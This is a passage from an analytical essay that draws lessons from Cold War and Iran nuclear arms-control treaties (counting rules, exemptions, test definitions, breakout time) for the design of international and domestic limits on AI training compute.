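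In June 1991 the Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of the pieces of equipment it had moved, about a quarter of the total, by the end of 1995. It also promised not to store the equipment in complete sets for military units, because complete sets would have been easier to return quickly. Other countries could not inspect the destruction, so the Soviet Union agreed to leave enough visible evidence for satellites to confirm it. Progress was slow, and six weeks before the deadline Russia said it couldn't afford to finish in time. The other members accepted a new deadline of 2000.

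A compute treaty that counted only the chips on its members' territory would give members the same incentive to move chips abroad before it took effect. Counting each owner's chips wherever they are would remove most of that incentive. Members could also base their limits on what each country held on a date before the talks began, although they would need reliable records from that date.

### Three divisions for the navy

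The Soviet military also reassigned three army divisions to its coastal defence forces and naval infantry. Their equipment stayed inside the treaty area, but the Soviet Union argued that it no longer counted because the treaty didn't cover naval forces. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, Soviet data at the signing left out more than 6,000 items held by these and other services. A corrected version in February 1991 still left out almost 5,500.

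The treaty counted all tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery in the area apart from listed exceptions, none of which was for coastal defence or naval infantry. The other 21 members therefore rejected the Soviet reading. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that some American officials put the move down to "plain old chiseling", while others thought the Soviet generals wanted to press the United States to negotiate about navies. Both explanations may be right. The withdrawal from Eastern Europe explains this transfer less well, since the transfer mainly changed the name of the service that held the weapons.

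The United States refused to ratify the treaty until the Soviet Union gave way. In March 1991 Soviet negotiators offered to count about half of the disputed weapons (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer U.S. 'Half a Loaf' on European Arms Treaty*), which was not enough. The *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), issued in Vienna on June 14, settled the dispute. The naval units kept their weapons, but the Soviet Union agreed to remove an equal number from its forces in the area: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery. The units also became subject to challenge inspections. Another 1,701 armoured personnel carriers, which guarded nuclear missile forces, remained outside the limits but could not increase in number.

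The statement was legally binding but formally separate, and neither government had to admit that it had misread the treaty. Under it, land-based equipment would count "irrespective of assignment" unless a text specifically exempted it. Some reductions also depended on definitions. The Soviet Union could remove 753 armoured vehicles from the count by replacing the seats on one side with ammunition racks, which made them a different type under the treaty.

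A compute rule that applied only to companies, or exempted military data centres, would have the same weakness. A government could transfer a cluster from a national laboratory to its defence ministry without physically moving any chips. Counting all the chips in a country "irrespective of assignment" would prevent this, but governments would then have to declare hardware they might prefer to keep secret.

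### Exceptions and outdated zones

The treaty exempted some weapons, including those used only for research. To prevent abuse, it required exempted weapons to be consistent with a country's normal practice. According to the American analysis, a country that had long kept about 50 tanks for research could not suddenly claim 500. A country that reported unusually many exempt items in more than two successive years also had to explain them if asked. A compute regulator could test exemptions for academic research or recommender systems in the same way, although normal practice is harder to establish in an industry that grows several times over in a few years.

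The CFE Treaty partly exempted internal security forces from its limits. Stanislav Lunev, a former Soviet military intelligence officer, claimed in *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* that Moscow later used this exemption on a large scale, with interior ministry troops holding thousands of exempt tanks, artillery pieces and other weapons. His claim should be treated with caution, because the exemption covered troop carriers, some helicopters and up to 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles per country, but not tanks or artillery.

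The regional limits caused trouble for longer. The Soviet Union had accepted low limits on active forces at the northern and southern edges of the treaty area. When it broke up in 1991, its successor states divided those limits, and Russia's share allowed it a total of 700 active tanks in its northern and southern flank districts. Russia soon wanted more forces in the Caucasus and sent weapons to Chechnya, exceeding the limits. In October 1995, American and Russian ministers agreed in principle to let Russia keep more weapons there than the treaty allowed, but fewer than it already had.

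In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre argue that simple rules are generally easier to keep, but that complicated ones have worked when only two countries had to agree and the limits applied in peacetime. The European treaty had complicated rules and 22 members, and in practice Washington and Moscow settled the dispute over the divisions between themselves, which annoyed several other members. A compute treaty with regional limits would need an agreed way to revise them, since countries may build their largest data centres in places nobody expected when they signed.

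## Counting launchers, warheads and tests in nuclear treaties

The Washington treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not the number a navy could build. Fifty years later, in May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT I, the first agreement to limit American and Soviet nuclear missiles. It capped the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. By the end of 1979, the United States had 80 percent more warheads on the same number of missiles, and the number of Soviet warheads had tripled.

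### More warheads on the same missiles

A launcher is a silo on land or a launch tube on a submarine. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build new silos and accepted a cap on submarine tubes, but the agreement did not limit bombers or warhead numbers. The United States was then fitting its missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets.

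Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* estimates both arsenals at the end of each year. The table adds up their figures for land-based and submarine missiles.

| End of year | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1,710 | 1,700 | 1,274 | 1,247 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
| 1975 | 1,710 | 6,112 | 2,358 | 2,649 |
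| 1979 | 1,710 | 7,232 | 2,391 | 6,003 |

The Soviet warhead figures may be too high, because Norris and Cochran had to assume that Soviet missiles with multiple warheads carried either as many as they could hold or the number the treaties assigned to them.

The American MIRV programme began before the limit on launchers, although the table seems to show that the limit made both countries put more warheads on each one. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) traces the programme to January 1965, when President Johnson authorised it, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The first test followed in August 1968. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) dates the first land-based missiles with MIRVs to August 1970 and the first on a submarine patrol to March 1971. By the end of 1971, months before SALT I, the United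 States already had about 3,100 warheads on its missiles. It had added no launchers since 1967, as the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1* notes, so the cap did not stop any American launcher construction then under way.

The causal claim is stronger for the Soviet Union, which had been adding about 200 land-based missiles a year. The freeze ended that growth, and from 1974 the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs instead. But it would probably have wanted them anyway once the Americans had them. Kieninger writes that SALT I spurred the arms race, but his evidence better supports the weaker claim that the agreement left MIRVs as the easiest way to keep expanding an arsenal.

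American officials knew this. In 1969 Gerard Smith, who led the US arms control agency, warned that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told senators in 1972 that the agreement confined competition to technology, where the United States had an advantage. The agreement therefore left warheads unlimited partly by choice and partly because a limit would have been hard to verify.

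Verifying the number of warheads was difficult, though, because satellites could detect silos but not how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, and the Soviet Union rejected inspections inside its bases. Flight tests were easier to observe, so a ban on testing MIRVs might have worked if both sides had accepted it before either had finished its tests.

A limit on the number of data centres would have the same gap, since a company could install chips that are four times as fast without adding a data centre. But companies also replace old chips for ordinary commercial reasons, so faster chips alone would not show that the limit had changed anyone's behaviour.

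### Counting a missile by its type

SALT II, which the two countries signed in June 1979, limited each side to 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as published by the American Presidency Project, allowed at most 1,320 of these to be launchers for missiles with MIRVs or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Each side could have at most 1,200 of those launchers, with at most 820 on land.

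To enforce these lower limits without opening missiles, the treaty counted by type. Once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if some carried a single warhead. The same applied to launchers. The Soviet Union had to count all its silos in two areas of Ukraine as MIRV launchers, including some that held older single-warhead missiles, because the silos looked so similar.

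The treaty also limited the warheads on each type of land-based missile to the highest number its owner had tested by May 1, 1979. That date was seven weeks before the signing, so neither side could raise its limit with a last round of tests. Even so, the count depended on what qualified as a test. According to Norris and Cochran, the figure for the Trident C-4, an American submarine missile, was seven because it had actually released seven warheads in flight. If simulated releases before the cut-off had counted, the figure would have been eight, the number the missile was designed to carry.

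SALT II also fixed an ambiguity about silos. SALT I had limited increases in their dimensions to 10 to 15 percent, but it was unclear whether diameter and depth could both grow by that much. Increasing only the diameter by 15 percent adds 32 percent to a silo's volume, while increasing both adds 52 percent. SALT II capped the increase in volume at 32 percent.

Under SALT II, either side could exempt a bomber from the limits by giving it "functionally related observable differences", visible features showing that it could not do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union promised to give 31 refuelling aircraft such features. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both governments broadly observed its limits for several years. In 1985 the United States took a missile submarine out of service to stay within them.

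A compute rule could likewise presume that a cluster is for training if its owner has used any cluster of the same design for training. To get an exemption for inference, the owner would have to make a physical change that prevented large-scale training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one such change, in which chips are placed in groups of 128 with fast links inside each group but links to the outside that are too slow for exchanging training updates. The chips could still serve users because text answers need little bandwidth. Inspectors would have to keep checking, since training methods that need less communication weaken this barrier and replacing a cable is much faster than rebuilding an aircraft.

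### Assigned warheads and actual warheads

START I, signed in 1991, was the first of these treaties to limit warheads directly, to 6,000 on each side. It assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, such as three for the American Minuteman III and eight for the Trident C-4, regardless of how many an individual missile carried. Bombers counted for fewer warheads than they could carry. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, even if it carried a dozen or more bombs. Each of the first 150 American bombers with them counted as ten, although it could carry up to 20.

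New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and counted the actual number on each missile. Every deployed bomber counted as one warhead. The next table applies these rules to an invented American force.

| Part of the force | Actual warheads | SALT II | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 land-based missiles of a type assigned three warheads, carrying one each | 200 | 200 launchers | 600 | 200 |
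| 100 submarine missiles of a type assigned eight, carrying four each | 400 | 100 launchers | 800 | 400 |
| 40 bombers with 20 cruise missiles each | 800 | 40 bombers | 400 | 40 |
| 20 bombers with 16 bombs each | 320 | 20 bombers | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,720 | 360, of which 340 fall under the lower limit | 1,820 | 660 |

SALT I would have counted only the 300 missile launchers. The START I total is close to the actual total only because an overcount of 800 on missiles nearly offsets an undercount of 700 on bombers. The New START count is correct for missiles but omits 1,060 bomber weapons.

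If the owner then fills every missile to its assigned number, the force gains 800 warheads and its New START count rises from 660 to 1,460. Its START I count doesn't change, because that treaty already counted every missile as full. START I therefore limited how many warheads a force could carry with every missile full, while New START limited how many the missiles actually carried at the time.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2018), the United States had 5,916 warheads under START I's counting rules but only 1,968 operationally deployed in December 2009. The totals differed because many missiles carried fewer warheads than the rules assigned to them, and because the rules still counted empty silos and stored bombers until their owner had destroyed or converted them.

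The low count for bombers gave both countries a reason to put weapons on them, and the negotiators were content with that. Bombers take hours to reach a target and their crews can turn back, so they are poorly suited to a surprise attack. They also normally carried no nuclear weapons, so counting the weapons on board would have given zero. The United States did not rush to take advantage of the low count, and planned to keep no more than 60 nuclear bombers under New START.

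A regulator can likewise count computing capacity or its use. Counting a cluster's H100-equivalents, whether or not they are running, is like the approach in START I. It requires little access but overstates the activity of an owner with idle chips. Counting the operations in a training run is closer to the approach in New START and requires access to records. Counting inference clusters at less than their full capacity would resemble the low count for bombers, but it would be riskier if the owner could quickly switch the clusters to training.

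New START relied on inspectors, who could choose a missile at a base and count the covered objects on it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2019), the American count on March 1, 2019 was 1,365 warheads on 656 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. Such a small excess is hard to confirm without inspections.

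New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, without verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States didn't respond before the treaty expired, which left the two countries with no legally binding limits on deploying strategic nuclear weapons.

### When several explosions are one test

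Treaties on nuclear testing faced a problem closer to that of training runs, because they had to define when several events count as one. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying a complete test ban required inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

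A 1974 treaty then limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. A country could have tried to stay within this limit by describing one large test as two smaller ones. The treaty's 1990 protocol therefore counts explosions at a test site as one test, and adds up their yields, if they take place within a circle two kilometres across and within a tenth of a second.

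A companion treaty of 1976 covered explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. It defines a group explosion by two conditions:

1. No more than five seconds pass between one explosion and the next.
2. Straight lines of up to 40 kilometres, each joining two of the explosion points, can connect them all.

Each explosion was still limited to 150 kilotons. A group could total up to 1,500 kilotons, but if the total exceeded 150, the other side had to be able to identify each explosion and measure its yield. The table shows how two 100-kiloton explosions count under each definition.

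| Distance and interval | Weapons test | Peaceful explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km, 0.05 seconds | One test of 200 kilotons, banned | One group, allowed if each explosion is measurable |
| 3 km, 0.05 seconds | Two tests, allowed | One group, allowed if each explosion is measurable |
| 30 km, 4 seconds | Two tests, allowed | One group, allowed if each explosion is measurable |
| 30 km, 10 seconds | Two tests, allowed | Two separate explosions, allowed |

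The 1976 definition lets explosions form a chain, much like the words "transitively connected" in Executive Order 14110. Ten explosions in a line, each 40 kilometres and four seconds from the next, form one group lasting 36 seconds and spanning 360 kilometres. The definition for weapons tests doesn't allow such chains, because all the explosions must occur within the same small circle and the same tenth of a second.

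Time and distance work as criteria for counting explosions because they determine whether seismometers can separate the signals. Splitting an explosion also changes its effect, since two 100-kiloton blasts on different days give a designer little evidence about whether a 200-kiloton weapon works. But a training run split in two can produce the same model as one continuous run, because the second half starts from the parameters the first half saved.

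A compute rule that copied these definitions would therefore be easy to avoid. If it combined runs less than 30 days apart, a developer could do 6 × 10^25 operations, wait 31 days and do 6 × 10^25 more. Neither run would reach the American threshold, although the finished model would have used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A better test is whether the second run used the parameters from the first and, for linked sites, whether they exchanged updates. This test also needs a limit, since many models may be built from one base model. Counting only the training that led to a particular model would exclude work done solely for other models built from the same base.

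The 1976 treaty's condition on measurement is more useful. A regulator could let a developer run several large jobs at once on linked sites if an inspector could tell them apart using the developer's records. Otherwise, the jobs would count as one run. This would give the developer a reason to keep clear records, since poor ones would raise the compute counted for a single run.

The test treaties also allowed for error. Designers can't predict the yield of a new weapon exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Estimates from distant seismometers could be wrong by a factor of two, about as much as honest estimates of training compute can differ. For the larger tests, the 1990 protocol let the other side take measurements at the site. A compute threshold similarly needs an allowance for small errors and a better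 measurement when the estimate is close to the limit.

### Breakout time in the Iran agreement

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran combined several limits because none of them would have been enough alone. Iran enriched uranium in centrifuges, which raise the share of the isotope a bomb needs. The agreement had four main limits on this work:

- Iran could enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges for ten years. It had previously installed nearly 20,000.
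- All of these had to be IR-1s, its oldest and slowest type.
- For 15 years, it could keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, as uranium hexafluoride.
- It could not enrich above 3.67 percent during those 15 years. A bomb usually takes about 90 percent.

The American negotiators aimed for a breakout time of at least one year. This was the time Iran would need, after breaking the agreement, to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. It is roughly

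breakout time = enrichment work still needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × work each does in a year)

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, which correspond to FLOP. A centrifuge's output in units per year corresponds to FLOP/s. By a rough calculation, enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,400 units. If each IR-1 centrifuge does 0.9 units a year, 5,060 centrifuges do about 4,550 units a year and would need about 14 months. Using the permitted stock of low-enriched uranium, which is already partly enriched, shortens this to about 12 months.

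Relaxing any one of the limits could have made the others ineffective. With about four times the permitted stock, Iran could have started entirely from low-enriched uranium and finished in under four months with the same centrifuges. With the permitted stock but centrifuges five times as fast, it would have needed less than two and a half months. The agreement therefore limited uranium and centrifuge types as well as the number of centrifuges.

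The equation for compute has the same form:

time to a training total = operations still needed ÷ (H100-equivalents × operations each does in a given time)

The number of chips corresponds to the number of centrifuges, and different types of chip can be counted together by converting them to H100-equivalents. An existing model corresponds to the uranium stock. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 1,000 H100s take 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP from scratch, but only six days if they start from a model already trained with 8 × 10^23 FLOP. To work out the breakout time from a limit on chips, a regulator therefore also needs to know which models a developer can start from.

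A stock of published models is much harder to limit than a stock of enriched uranium. Iran shipped most of its low-enriched uranium to Russia, and could have used each kilogram only once. Anyone can copy a published model at almost no cost, and nobody can reliably recall it.

The amount of training needed for a given AI capability also keeps falling as algorithms improve, whereas physics fixes the amount of enrichment needed for a bomb. If the training requirement falls to a third each year, a breakout time of 12 months shrinks to four after one year. To keep it at 12, a treaty would have to remove two thirds of unmonitored chips every year. The treaty could also require closer monitoring of existing clusters, so that other countries would notice a violation sooner.

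The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits the following year. This shows that a breakout time helps only if governments are willing to use it, though it is little evidence of whether the time was calculated correctly. The estimate also covered only the time to make material for one bomb at known sites. It left out the time to build the weapon and the possibility of a secret plant, just as a training compute total leaves out hidden clusters and later improvements to the model.

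### How far the comparison holds

A missile silo has only one purpose, so a cap on silos does not harm the civilian economy. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and note that private companies develop most AI. A low limit on chips would restrict much harmless work. Daley places computing clusters between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and the biotechnology industry's fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A cluster is as visible as a silo, but, as with a fermenter, its different uses are hard to tell apart.

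Regulators therefore need to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each data centre keep a register of its chips' activity, which inspectors would check. The data centre would have to show that its unexplained chip-hours were too few for a banned run. A site with 5,000 H100s has 10.8 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40 percent of rated speed, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours, so the site would have to account for more than 93 percent of its total. But 20 linked sites of this size could each leave 1 percent unexplained and together have enough chip-hours for three such runs. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the unexplained chip-hours across all the sites.

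Chips also differ from missiles because a developer with fewer chips can train for longer, while a country limited to 100 missiles can't make up for the limit by waiting. The Iran agreement is therefore a better model for compute than the missile treaties, since slow centrifuges can eventually enrich as much uranium as fast ones.

The political conditions may also be less favourable. Some nuclear treaties worked partly because both sides accepted that they were roughly equal and that neither could win a war. If a small lead in AI could become permanent, the leading country would have much less reason to accept limits. Daley therefore considers a weaker agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance but may still carry them out. Even this agreement could stall, because monitoring reveals secrets. Each side would restrict what inspectors see, and the resulting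 uncertainty would lead opponents at home to demand more inspections.

A domestic regulator has a much easier job because it can order a company to hand over records, question employees under oath, impose fines and change a definition without the company's consent. SALT II contained a general promise not to circumvent the treaty, but if the two governments disagreed about its meaning, they could only discuss it in a joint commission. A court can enforce a similar clause against a company that split a training run to escape a duty. National regulators therefore have less reason to copy the treaties' cruder rules, such as counting silos or assuming that every missile of a type carries the same number of warheads. Negotiators adopted those rules because they couldn't look inside the silos or missiles.
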